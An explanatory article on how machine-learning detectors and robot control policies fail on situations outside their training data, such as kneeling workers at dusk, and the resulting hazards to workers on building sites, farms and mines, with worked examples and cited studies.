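# Out-of-distribution failures of machine learning in unstructured workplaces and the hazards to workers

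## What is an out-of-distribution failure, and what makes a workplace unstructured?

An out-of-distribution failure is a wrong output from a machine-learning system in a situation that was rare or absent in its training data. Such failures matter for worker safety because machine learning now steers vehicles and robots among workers, slows machines when someone comes close, and warns of danger. Building sites, farms and mines are especially prone to these failures because the ground, weather, objects and people there keep changing.

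In a hypothetical case, a wheel loader has a rear camera and software meant to stop the machine when a person is behind it. The developers trained the software on pictures of workers, nearly all standing and nearly all in daylight. One evening at dusk, a worker kneels behind the loader to tighten a hose coupling. The software does not detect the worker, and the loader keeps reversing. The camera works and the program runs as it did in testing, where its results may have been excellent. Real detectors also find kneeling workers less reliably than standing ones.

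### Training, and what it assumes

Developers use machine learning to fit a learned system's behaviour to data, instead of writing rules for it. The software on the loader is a detector, a learned system that finds people or objects in sensor data. A policy is a learned system that uses sensor data to choose a robot's movements.

To train a detector, developers gather images x and attach the right answer y to each, here "person" or "no person". An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers f(x) agree with y as closely as it can manage. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write the quantity that the algorithm minimises as an average over n training examples:

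(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures the error on one example. Every term in the sum comes from a training image, so a kind of image missing from the training set has no direct influence on the result. The average estimates the expected error over the training distribution, which is the range of situations the training data came from and how often each occurs. The procedure does not minimise error outside this distribution.

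Developers who rely on a machine learning system assume that future data will resemble past data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) writes this assumption as P_test(X,Y) = P_train(X,Y) and notes that it rarely holds in practice. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call it the "closed-world assumption". A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution contains it rarely or never. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (2022) points out that in robots, the resulting loss of performance can be dangerous as well as inconvenient.

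Testing does not remove the assumption, because developers usually test on images that they held back from the same collection. The results can therefore hide serious failures. Suppose the loader's detector finds 99% of ordinary workers but none who kneel at dusk. If those kneeling workers make up 0.5% of the people in the test images, the measured recall (the share of people present that the detector finds) is 98.5%. With a paving crew where a third of the people kneel at dusk, recall drops to 66%. If the test images contain no such workers, the test does not directly measure how well the detector finds them.

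However, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with nuisance features (parts of the input with no bearing on the answer) can be enough to break or even reverse this pattern. Where the pattern holds, test scores help a buyer rank detectors, but they don't guarantee how many kneeling workers any one detector will find.

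### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint probability of inputs x and answers y has changed. That probability factors in two ways, p(x,y) = p(y|x)p(x) = p(x|y)p(y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, derives the three standard kinds of shift from these factorizations.

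In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. For the loader at dusk, the pictures are darker and the postures different, but a kneeling worker is still a person. Although a perfect detector would need no change, the real detector's training did little to make it accurate on such pictures. Hodge and colleagues list several causes, including a blurred camera, a worn mounting that vibrates, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and use of the machine in places its makers did not intend. They also mention data that are too dangerous to collect. This is a problem for safety equipment, since few developers will put people in the path of a moving machine to photograph them.

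Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose one in fifty training images shows a person, but one in five images does at harvest, when a picking crew works around the machine. Suppose also that a certain blurred shape is ten times as likely to appear in an image with a person as in one without. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the shape is a person is about 17% at the training frequencies and about 71% at harvest. A detector that fits the training frequencies and reports a person only above 50% will not report the shape at harvest, even though it is probably a picker. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift, such as a type of vehicle missing from the training labels.

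Concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged but changes p(y|x), so the same input now calls for a different answer. *Essential H&S Requirements for Industrial Machines Equipped with Machine Learning* (Steijn, Janssens and colleagues, 2018) describes a welding robot that starts welding before the people nearby have put on their goggles. Its data contained no incidents only because the workers had always worn goggles, but from this it wrongly learned that welding is a low-risk operation. The type of shift depends partly on what the robot measures. If it has no sensor for goggles, its inputs are the same as before and only the right answer has changed, which is concept shift. If it has a camera that registers goggles, bare eyes are an unfamiliar input, which is covariate shift.

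It also becomes unclear when the training data do not overlap with the data met in use. If no training image resembles the kneeling worker, the training data do not determine p(y|x) for that picture, so there is no earlier value to compare the new one with. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) treats the usual definitions of concept shift as ill-defined in this case, and instead compares training inputs with the inputs from use that a matching procedure pairs them with.

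For policies, the analogous distinction is between what the robot observes and how the world responds to its actions. Night changes the observations, while a change in the tyres' grip on the ground alters the effect of a steering or braking command, even if the camera picture is the same.

### Inside the operating domain but outside the training

Manufacturers state the conditions in which a machine is meant to work, called its operating domain (or "operational design domain" in standards). A machine can meet unfamiliar conditions even inside this domain, as Hodge and colleagues show with a diagram of nested regions.

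The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. C, the operating domain, lies inside W. The model's region, M, is an approximation of C learned in training, and it leaves parts of C uncovered. M also has gaps, labelled B, where the data were available but the model's structure or the training process failed to capture them. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the regions with a car's traffic-sign detector, and each region has a counterpart on a building site.

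| Where the situation lies | Traffic-sign example from Hodge and colleagues | Building-site counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Outside C | A Chinese sign, for a car developed for Europe | Snow, for a loader whose manual excludes snow |
| Inside C, outside M | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | The worker kneeling at dusk |
| In B, a gap within M | A sign left unlearned because the training settings favoured the overall score | A posture that is well represented in the data but that the finished detector still misses |

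The loader's manual may well permit work at dusk with people on foot nearby. If so, the kneeling worker is inside C but still unlike the pictures the model was trained on. Adding training pictures can shrink the uncovered part of C, but a gap in B may require a different model or a different way of training it.

The operating domain, C, is written down in terms such as rainfall or maximum wind speed, so a supervisor can compare it with the conditions on site. M has no such description. It results from the data and the training, and nobody can find its boundary by inspecting the machine. The safety case is the documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its claims cover C, but the detector performs well only in the parts of M outside its gaps.

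When the loader's detector misses the worker, its output is the same as for an empty yard. This is a silent failure, a wrong output with no warning or error signal. Engineers can add an OOD detector, a function that estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, and connect it to a fallback such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a person. However, the OOD detector may not work well enough.

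### The factory cell and the building site

An unstructured environment is a workplace where nobody controls the layout, objects, surfaces, weather or people to suit the machine. The clearest contrast is the fenced robot cell in a factory. *Working Safely with Robot Workers* (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, March 2016) describes what the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends for such cells: barriers with gates that stop the robot when they open, clearance around its moving parts, adequate lighting, and floor markings that show how far it can reach. These measures are meant to keep people away from the robot, but they also hold much of its surroundings constant, which matters a good deal for machine learning.

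A building site differs most obviously from a factory robot's cell in its layout. *BIM-assisted object recognition for the on-site autonomous robotic assembly of discrete structures* (2019) notes that a factory robot can blindly repeat predefined instructions, whereas a building site keeps changing as the work advances. Many construction tasks have no single fixed location, and crews often improvise them. *Task-Aware Positioning for Improvisational Tasks in Mobile Construction Robots* (2026) cites an activity analysis in which 47.8% of productive work time went on auxiliary work such as site preparation, material handling and setting up tools. Much of that work is moving things and people around, so the scene in front of a camera can be new from one hour to the next.

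The rows in an orchard may stay fixed, but most other conditions vary. The ground is irregular and the light changes, and *Agibot* (2026) also lists biological variability and moving obstacles among the differences from industrial settings. Leaves hide fruit and presumably also the people picking it. The same tree looks different in March and in September, a problem that *Advanced techniques and applications of LiDAR Place Recognition in Agricultural Environments* (2026) describes as seasonal appearance change. A factory can order identical parts, but *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) notes that harvesting robots have to deal with dense canopies and irregular crop shapes.

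Developers also have to anticipate the objects that people bring into outdoor spaces. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports a controlled safety test in which a park-cleaning robot's vision failed to detect the leg of a charcoal grill. This one miss does not prove a gap in the training data, since the camera may have resolved such a small object badly.

People work in factories too, but in fewer places and roles. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot cell without a full enclosure, where a neural network monitors two zones. The robot stops if anything occupies more than 0.1% of the inner zone, and slows to 70% of its normal speed if something enters only the outer zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. The developers present the setup as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. Workers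 repeatedly triggered the monitor when they approached a fixed workstation to load or unload material. On a building site, however, a person may approach a machine from any side, carrying anything, for reasons unrelated to the machine.

What counts as "unstructured" depends on the task, and writers disagree about where the boundary lies. *BotanicGarden* (2023), a dataset for robot navigation, applies the word to scenes that lack clear and regular features, including underground sites. *Occupancy Map Building through Bayesian Exploration* (2017) calls underground mines structured, because their corridors guide an exploring robot along an obvious path. Both usages are reasonable, since a tunnel can be easy to map and still be a hard place to find a person. For worker safety, the useful criterion is how much of the sensors' input someone has fixed in advance.

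### How the concern entered occupational safety

The machine-learning paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot whose strategies, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor, and the risk of "silent and unpredictable bad decisions" on unfamiliar inputs. In occupational safety research, Murashov and colleagues had already written that service robots work in unstructured and unpredictable places. They noted that poor sensing in bad weather could lead to an incorrect response and an injury, but did not connect this with training data.

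A report of 28 August 2018 by the Dutch research organisation TNO for the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment was apparently the first in the occupational safety literature to connect out-of-distribution failures with unstructured workplaces. In *Emergent Risks to Workplace Safety*, Jansen, van der Beek and colleagues (2018) studied cobots, robots that share a workspace with people. They warned that machine learning can create risks, particularly when the current situation differs from the one in which the learning took place, because the learned model is then "not applicable to the current situation". Among the environmental risks they listed the use of robots in unstructured environments, "such as building sites or newly configured production lines". The second example shows that a factory can become unstructured when it is rearranged.

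These passages come from the report's literature survey. They are forecasts by safety specialists, not findings from accident data, and the report was mainly about warehouse logistics. Its argument about fences still holds, though. Fencing off a cobot would defeat its purpose, so Jansen and colleagues concluded that a reliable "soft cage" of sensors and software must replace the fence. Where that software is a learned detector, an out-of-distribution failure leaves a gap in the protection. According to a companion TNO report published the following month, systems that have passed only laboratory tests pose risks in an industrial setting, because a test environment usually cannot reproduce the full context of use.

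### Hazard, risk and the workers exposed

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a reversing loader or a suspended load. Risk combines the chance that the hazard leads to an incident with the severity of the resulting harm. *Opkomend risico voor arbeidsveiligheid door inzet van robots op de werkvloer* (Steijn, Luiijf and van der Beek, 2016), an earlier TNO report on robots in the workplace, starts from this traditional definition and adds vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that influence the chance of an incident. A gap in a detector's training fits that description. The same gap may matter little on a light, slow floor cleaner and a great deal on a wheel loader, and it can injure someone only if people are present.

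The workers most obviously exposed are those near the machine, such as the person kneeling behind the loader, the picker in the next row, or the worker loading a robot cell. Many of them do not operate the machine and cannot tell what its detector has registered. Jansen and colleagues caution that too much trust, such as the belief that "the robot can see me", can itself lead to high-risk behaviour.

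Workers who supervise machines are exposed differently, because they are often the fallback when a machine fails. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) surveyed robots across several domains and found reports of longer operation only in structured or restricted settings. Wherever developers disclosed the fallback, it was a person. That person may have to step in, sometimes physically, when the machine's behaviour is least predictable.

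Other workers depend on a learned system only for its warnings. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) tested software that flags people standing under crane loads. The software missed about 15% of the video clips that people had judged unsafe (a recall of 0.852). In some of these clips the crane's hook was out of view, so the software detected no suspended load. A worker under the load then gets no alarm and can be hurt even if no machine makes a wrong movement.

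## Why do learned detectors miss workers who look unlike the training data?

A detector can miss a worker in the same way whether it controls a loader's brakes or only sounds an alarm under a crane. The error arises in a short series of calculations that ends with a yes-or-no decision about each possible person.

### From image to box

A camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. Most current detectors are neural networks, which turn the grid into a list of people in roughly five steps:

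1. The software resizes the image to a standard size. A worker far from the camera may end up only a few dozen pixels tall.
2. The network calculates features, which are numbers that measure how strongly each part of the image matches certain patterns. Early layers measure edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a helmet above a pair of shoulders.
3. At many places in the image, the network proposes a candidate box and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for "person".
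4. The software deletes every candidate that scores below a fixed threshold.
5. It removes duplicate boxes around the same person and sends the rest to the planner, the program that decides how the machine moves.

Suppose the threshold is 0.45 and the worker kneeling behind the loader scores 0.38. The software deletes the candidate, so the planner receives an empty list and treats the path as clear. The planner never receives the 0.38, which might have justified slowing down. The next camera frame may not help, because the worker is still kneeling in the same light and will probably get a similar score.

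A lower threshold would keep this candidate, but it would also keep any shadow or stack of sacks that scores 0.38. Developers usually settle the matter on a set of labelled validation images. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, chose 0.45 for a person detector because it gave the highest F1 score on 50 construction images showing 128 people. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, which is the share of reported boxes that really contain a person:

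F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

At this threshold, recall was 87.5%, so the detector missed 16 of the 128 people even on images from the same collection as its training data. F1 weights recall and precision equally, although missing a worker can be far worse than stopping for a shadow.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the network has proposed a box for the person, which it often has. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street photographs. YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, missed 5.9% of pedestrians when every candidate box counted, 31.3% at a threshold of 0.5, and 62.0% at 0.75. Most of the people it missed at 0.5 therefore had a box with too low a score, although some of those boxes may have matched a person by luck. In other cases, lowering the threshold recovers little. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar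 (2026) changed the surroundings of objects in photographs and concluded that the detectors mostly failed to form a valid candidate box.

### Features that happened to accompany people

The labels in a training set show only where each person is, so training strengthens any feature that helps separate people from the background in those images. Some of these features, such as an upright outline or bare ground under the boots, just happened to appear with people in the images. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. Because the shortcut works on the training images, the training loss stays low and training does not correct it.

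A simplified calculation shows how a shortcut could produce the score of 0.38. It treats each feature as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score, though real networks combine features in more complicated ways. Suppose the kneeling worker's helmet, shoulders and vest bring the log-odds to −0.49, which corresponds to 0.38. If an upright outline with two legs adds 2.0, the same worker standing up reaches 1.51, a score of 0.82. Nearly everyone in the training images was standing, so the heavy weight on the outline did no harm during training.

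*Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, explains that surroundings help to identify an object when something hides part of it or when its own edges and corners are not distinctive enough. A detector that ignored everything outside the body might therefore miss some of the half-hidden workers it now finds. But relying on surroundings becomes a problem when they change.

Zlotnikov and colleagues measured this with five detectors and COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They cut out single objects and placed them on other natural backgrounds, leaving the objects' appearance unchanged. Depending on the detector, misses per image rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly overlooked objects rather than mistaking them for something else. Rotating an object within its original scene had a similar effect, increasing misses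 by 94% on average.

Pasting can leave visible traces, but Zlotnikov and colleagues report the same pattern in unedited photographs. But detection was best on backgrounds with a moderate statistical association with the object, and worse on both the least and the most typical ones. Training on images with altered contexts improved results on both the original and the altered photographs, so developers can recover part of the loss.

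Clothing may also cause detectors to miss workers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, drove three cars towards a pedestrian dummy in the dark and under two levels of crosswalk lighting. Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that two of the cars hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, and that neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips. The third car avoided it in all but one run. The institute's president notes in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that roadway workers wear such clothing for their safety. The tests measured only braking, so they don't show whether the cause was a gap in the training data or glare in the camera. The third car's result suggests that manufacturers can solve the problem.

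### A failing group inside a good average

A detector can perform well on average but poorly on a particular group, such as workers kneeling at dusk. Machine-learning researchers call this hidden stratification. A test set may contain too few members of the group to reveal the problem.

Suppose a test set contains 128 people, of whom about three (2%) are kneeling or bending. A detector that misses half of all such workers still has a one in eight chance of finding all three, in which case the test won't reveal the weakness. If it misses one of them, overall recall falls by less than one percentage point. To detect the weakness, developers need to include many more of these workers in the test and calculate recall for them separately.

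Average precision, the usual score for detectors, can hide a large rise in misses because it summarises precision over the whole range of recall as the threshold varies. In the experiment with new backgrounds, the detector YOLO26M kept 93% of its average precision, but its misses per image rose by 159% at a fixed threshold of 0.25. A machine on site also runs at a fixed threshold, so the number of misses matters more for the people near it.

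### Kneeling and bending workers in rendered scenes

Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula of Gritt Robotics tested how much posture alone affects detection. The company's robots move among crews on solar construction sites, where workers kneel behind piles of material and bend beneath the panels. Isolating the effect of posture is hard with photographs because a kneeling worker usually differs from a standing one in other ways too.

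One experiment used 200 computer-rendered construction scenes, with the positions of the people, the cameras and the lighting held fixed. Each scene was rendered with the original human figures, then with four new figures standing upright in their place, and then with the new figures in kneeling and bent poses taken from site images. The detector was YOLO11s, a small network already trained on COCO, then trained further on 200 construction photographs showing 536 people. A person was counted as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area they covered together.

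The comparison covered 968 people. The detector found 54.6% of the new figures when they stood, and recall fell by about 17 percentage points (95% interval, 14 to 20) when they knelt or bent. Replacing the original standing figures with the new ones had raised recall by about 17 points, so the look of the rendered bodies mattered as much as their posture. The detector was not trained on rendered images, and its recall was much higher on real validation photographs, so the difference between postures is more informative than either recall figure alone.

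Crouching also makes a person shorter in the image, and small figures are harder to detect. To separate this effect from posture, Agarwal and colleagues selected 130 people in 79 scenes who were clear of the image edge and did not overlap much with others. The researchers then matched box heights in two ways.

| Comparison among the 130 people | Fall in recall for kneeling and bent poses | 95% interval |
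|---|---|---|
| Original sizes | 29.2 points | 20.8 to 38.1 |
| Standing figures shrunk to match | 17.7 points | 10.2 to 25.6 |
| Kneeling and bent figures enlarged to match | 24.6 points | 16.4 to 33.3 |

Size accounts for part of the gap, but about 18 to 25 points remain. Posture still changes the outline and how much of the body is visible, so the experiment does not show which of these the detector depends on.

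The training set had only 200 photographs, and a better-trained detector might cope, so Agarwal and colleagues also tried OWLv2, which detects whatever a text prompt names, without training it on construction images. Across all 968 people, its recall fell by 14.7 points for the kneeling and bent poses and by 10.0 points at matched height. Among the 130 selected people, however, the intervals for OWLv2 included zero. The weakness is probably not limited to one small training set, but it is unknown how large the weakness would be on a real site. The company also did not test whether training on the rendered scenes would improve detection in real footage.

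### How annotation removes the same workers

Collecting more video to correct this weakness may not give a developer more pictures of kneeling workers, because automatic annotation can discard the useful frames.

Gritt's researchers used one program to find people and estimate the positions of their joints. To keep the pose labels reliable, they kept only people with a detection score of at least 0.5 and an average joint uncertainty of at most 150 millimetres. After they removed near-duplicates, 3,762 people remained, of whom only 84 (2.2%) were kneeling, squatting or bent over. The share was just under 1% in the company's own footage and 10.5% in construction images from elsewhere.

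To learn whether the filter was partly responsible, the researchers first sorted the rejected people by estimated pose. This check was unreliable because the rejected people's joints were uncertain by definition, and when the researchers added similar errors to trustworthy poses, many of those also came out as kneeling or bent. They then used four other clues: the shape of the person's box, the vertical span of the body, joints aligned with the surrounding scene, and the appearance of the cropped image. By these measures, people in low poses passed the filter 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as people in other poses.

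At a ratio of 0.5, for example, a true share of 4.4% would shrink to about 2.2%. The real share before filtering remains uncertain, because each clue can be wrong about a pose and nobody had checked the rejected examples by hand. The rule on joint uncertainty seems to cause most of the loss. A person may still have a good box when the program cannot locate their knees, and a person detector needs only the box. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping such boxes for training, though they have not yet tested the effect.

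The audit covers only people the first detector found. If that detector also misses kneeling workers, as the rendered scenes suggest, some of them never reach the filter. If a company then trains its next detector on the output of the last one, the new detector could miss kneeling workers too.

### Hidden legs on real streets

Results from rendered figures don't establish whether detectors have similar trouble with real people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on a much larger collection, 194,909 pedestrians in photographs from 31 European cities. Annotators had marked 17 points on each body, mostly joints, and recorded whether each was visible. Five of the detectors were built for pedestrians, and the other three were versions of the general-purpose YOLOv12, one of which the researchers had trained further on pedestrians.

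At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. For each joint, the researchers compared the miss rate of people with that joint hidden to the miss rate of people with it visible.

| Hidden part | Average rise in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Ankle or knee | about 23 percentage points |
| Hip | about 18 points |
| Shoulder or elbow | about 13 points |
| Wrist | about 11 points |
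| Ear | about 6 points |
| Eye or nose | about 4 points |

By region, the average rise was 21.1 points for the lower body, 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These effects can't be added together, because a parked car that hides an ankle usually hides the knee as well. The order is striking because a person looking at the same photograph could probably recognize someone from the head and shoulders alone. Material piles on building sites and crops on farms can hide legs in the same way as parked cars.

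Cascade R-CNN, a network built to detect pedestrians, missed 5.6% of people overall, and a hidden left ankle raised its miss rate by 6.4 percentage points. The larger, general-purpose YOLOv12 missed 18.9% overall, and the same hidden ankle raised its miss rate by 32.9 points. A buyer can therefore reduce this weakness considerably by choosing a different detector.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people with straight, closely aligned legs more often than people who were walking, by 6.8 points on average. This need not contradict the Gritt result, because the study had no category for kneeling and grouped every noticeably bent knee with walking legs. It mostly compares people standing still with people in mid-stride.

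Straight elbows were three times as common as bent ones in the study's photographs, yet detectors missed people with straight elbows more often, by 4.9 points. Rarity in the data is therefore not the only thing that makes a person hard to detect. Some common postures may give the network a less distinctive outline.

### Hazard alarms for safe workers

Shortcuts can also produce the opposite error. Some construction researchers now use vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. Such a model could warn that a worker is too close to an excavator without separate rules for distance. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) tested whether two of these models use the distance.

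Zhou removed all the workers from real site photographs, then made two versions of each scene by pasting one worker back in, near the excavator in one version and well clear of it in the other. After manual screening, 355 pairs remained. Zhou tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and InternVL3.5 with 8 billion. Each model was asked whether the visible worker was inside the machine's operating zone or close enough for a collision hazard, and could answer only "hazard" or "safe".

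Qwen classified 74% of the safe scenes as hazardous. InternVL classified every scene as hazardous, so its output could not distinguish safe scenes from dangerous ones. Moving the worker farther away made little difference to Qwen's results. In the quarter of safe scenes with the greatest distances, it still classified 66% as hazardous.

Yet the models' internal calculations did contain information about distance. Zhou trained a simple classifier to read "near" or "far" from them. Given one near and one far image at random, it ranked them correctly about 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. To explain why this information did not settle the answer, Zhou split each model's hazard score S into parts:

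S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, b is the average score of the far scenes, Δ is the average change in score when the worker is moved close, and ε is the remaining variation. The model outputs "hazard" when S is above zero. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62, so the average far scene already scored above zero. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was only 1.03.

The high starting score came largely from having a worker and an excavator in the same picture. With the worker removed, Qwen classified only 11% of the scenes as hazardous. Adding a worker anywhere raised its score 2.4 times as much as then moving that worker into the danger zone. The ratio for InternVL was 3.2, although it classified the scenes as hazardous even without a worker. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which knowledge of popular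 subjects interferes with counting and identification.

Edited pictures might exaggerate the problem, so Zhou also tested Qwen on 140 unedited photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes. The distance classifier did little better than chance on these photographs, so the finding that the models encode distance holds for the controlled pairs but may not extend to crowded real scenes.

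A system with these rates would make a poor alarm. Suppose a site camera sends it 1,000 such pictures, 10 of which show a real hazard. At Qwen's rates on the unedited photographs, the system would raise about 9 correct alarms and 877 false ones. Workers who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore all of them, including the correct ones, or switch the system off.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. Zhou achieved a better balance by adjusting Qwen's internal state only when the distance classifier indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen still flagged 78% of the dangerous scenes, and the share of safe scenes it cleared rose from 36% to 58%. The same method changed none of InternVL's answers.

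### The strongest current models

Much larger models might be expected to make fewer of these mistakes, and the best now answer simple questions correctly nearly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer easily. A typical question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

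The same five models scored lower on consistency. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and this stricter score requires a model to answer all four correctly on every repeated attempt. The models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter score is more relevant to a safety camera, which has to be right about the same worker repeatedly and from slightly different angles.

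Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that these errors included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

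*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is even more selective, because it excludes questions that models already answered reliably. Three people had to answer each of its 2,876 visual questions correctly before it was included. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, solving 65.6% in at least one of three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. Counting the people around a machine is a similar task, although neither test measures performance on site footage. A detector on a moving machine must also process many frames a second, so it usually has to use a far smaller network than these models do.

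## What do learned robot controllers do in unfamiliar situations?

A policy moves the robot, so each of its outputs affects what the sensors measure next, whereas a detector only labels camera images. One poor movement can put the robot in a situation its training didn't cover, even if nothing else in the workplace has changed.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Developers train policies mainly by imitation or by reinforcement. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records what the robot senses and what the person commands. Training then adjusts the policy until its actions match the person's as closely as possible. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, it minimises

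E_{s ~ d*} [ℓ(s, π)]

where π is the policy, ℓ measures its mismatch with the expert in state s, and d* is the distribution of states that the expert visits. A state that the expert never enters has no weight in this average.

Reinforcement learning trains a robot using a reward, a number that is higher when the robot does better. The robot tries different actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The robot makes many mistakes along the way, so it also practices recovering from them. Training on a real machine would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers do much of it in simulation.

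Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, trained the balance controller described in *Introducing Helix 02* entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. The company used domain randomisation, which means randomly varying properties of the simulated world, such as friction or mass. This exposed the controller to many versions of the world, but only within the ranges that the developers chose. Developers can also combine the two methods. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used reinforcement learning to raise its general-purpose policies' success rates on real tasks.

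### From an image and an instruction to movement

Many general-purpose robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how Physical Intelligence's model of that name does this:

1. The robot supplies its camera images, a short history of earlier images and the current angles of its joints. A person or another program supplies the instruction, such as "open the fridge door".
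2. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, which already had general training on images and text, converts all this into internal features.
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses these features to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of commands for the joints or the gripper.
4. The robot carries out part of the chunk, takes new images and starts again.

Google's RT-2 produces actions the way a language model produces words (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*). Figure's Helix pairs a slow model for goals with a fast policy that issues 200 commands a second.

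All of these steps still run when the situation is unfamiliar. The action expert produces a chunk of actions for any set of images, just as a detector produces scores for any picture, and the robot carries out those actions unless another part of the system intervenes.

### How errors compound

Suppose an operator demonstrates driving a mower between two rows of fruit trees, always keeping to the middle. The policy copies this well but once steers slightly too far left. The camera now shows the left-hand trees closer than in any demonstration, so the next command is less reliable and may take the mower farther off course.

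To put numbers on this, let e be the probability of a wrong action at each step, as long as the mower is in states that the demonstrations cover. Each wrong step costs 1, and the run lasts T steps. The pessimistic assumption is that after its first mistake the policy gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake falls on step t with a probability of at most e, and it then costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding up all the steps gives

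expected cost ≤ e[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2

For long runs, this grows with the square of T. The table assumes ten commands a second and one mistake per thousand commands (e = 0.001).

| Length of run | Steps (T) | Expected wrong steps if each mistake affects only one step | Expected wrong steps if the policy never recovers | eT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
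| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 40 seconds | 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the cost without recovery. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved more generally, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, that imitation can add a cost of up to eT². Their bound is about twice the sum above because e is the probability of a mistake averaged over the whole run, and mistakes may cluster at the start. If they all fall on the first step, the probability of a mistake there is eT, and that mistake adds cost at all T steps.

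This is a worst case. A mower slightly off centre may still get a steering command good enough to bring it back, particularly if the operator sometimes drifted and corrected during the demonstrations. However, one cannot tell from a low error rate on recorded demonstrations whether the policy can recover.

### Corrections in the robot's own states

More demonstrations of perfect driving help little, because they show the same states. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects examples from the missing states. Developers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it drive. An expert then supplies the right action for each state the policy reached, including the bad ones. The developers add these examples to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it and repeat the process.

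After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about

uTe + a constant

e is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs at most five steps to recover, u is 5. With e still at 0.001, a run of 400 steps then adds about 2 to the cost, plus the constant, and doubling the run to 800 steps only raises the 2 to 4.

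Ross and colleagues tested imitation learning in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. With the ordinary method, more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with roughly 1,000 examples in each, the kart no longer fell off.

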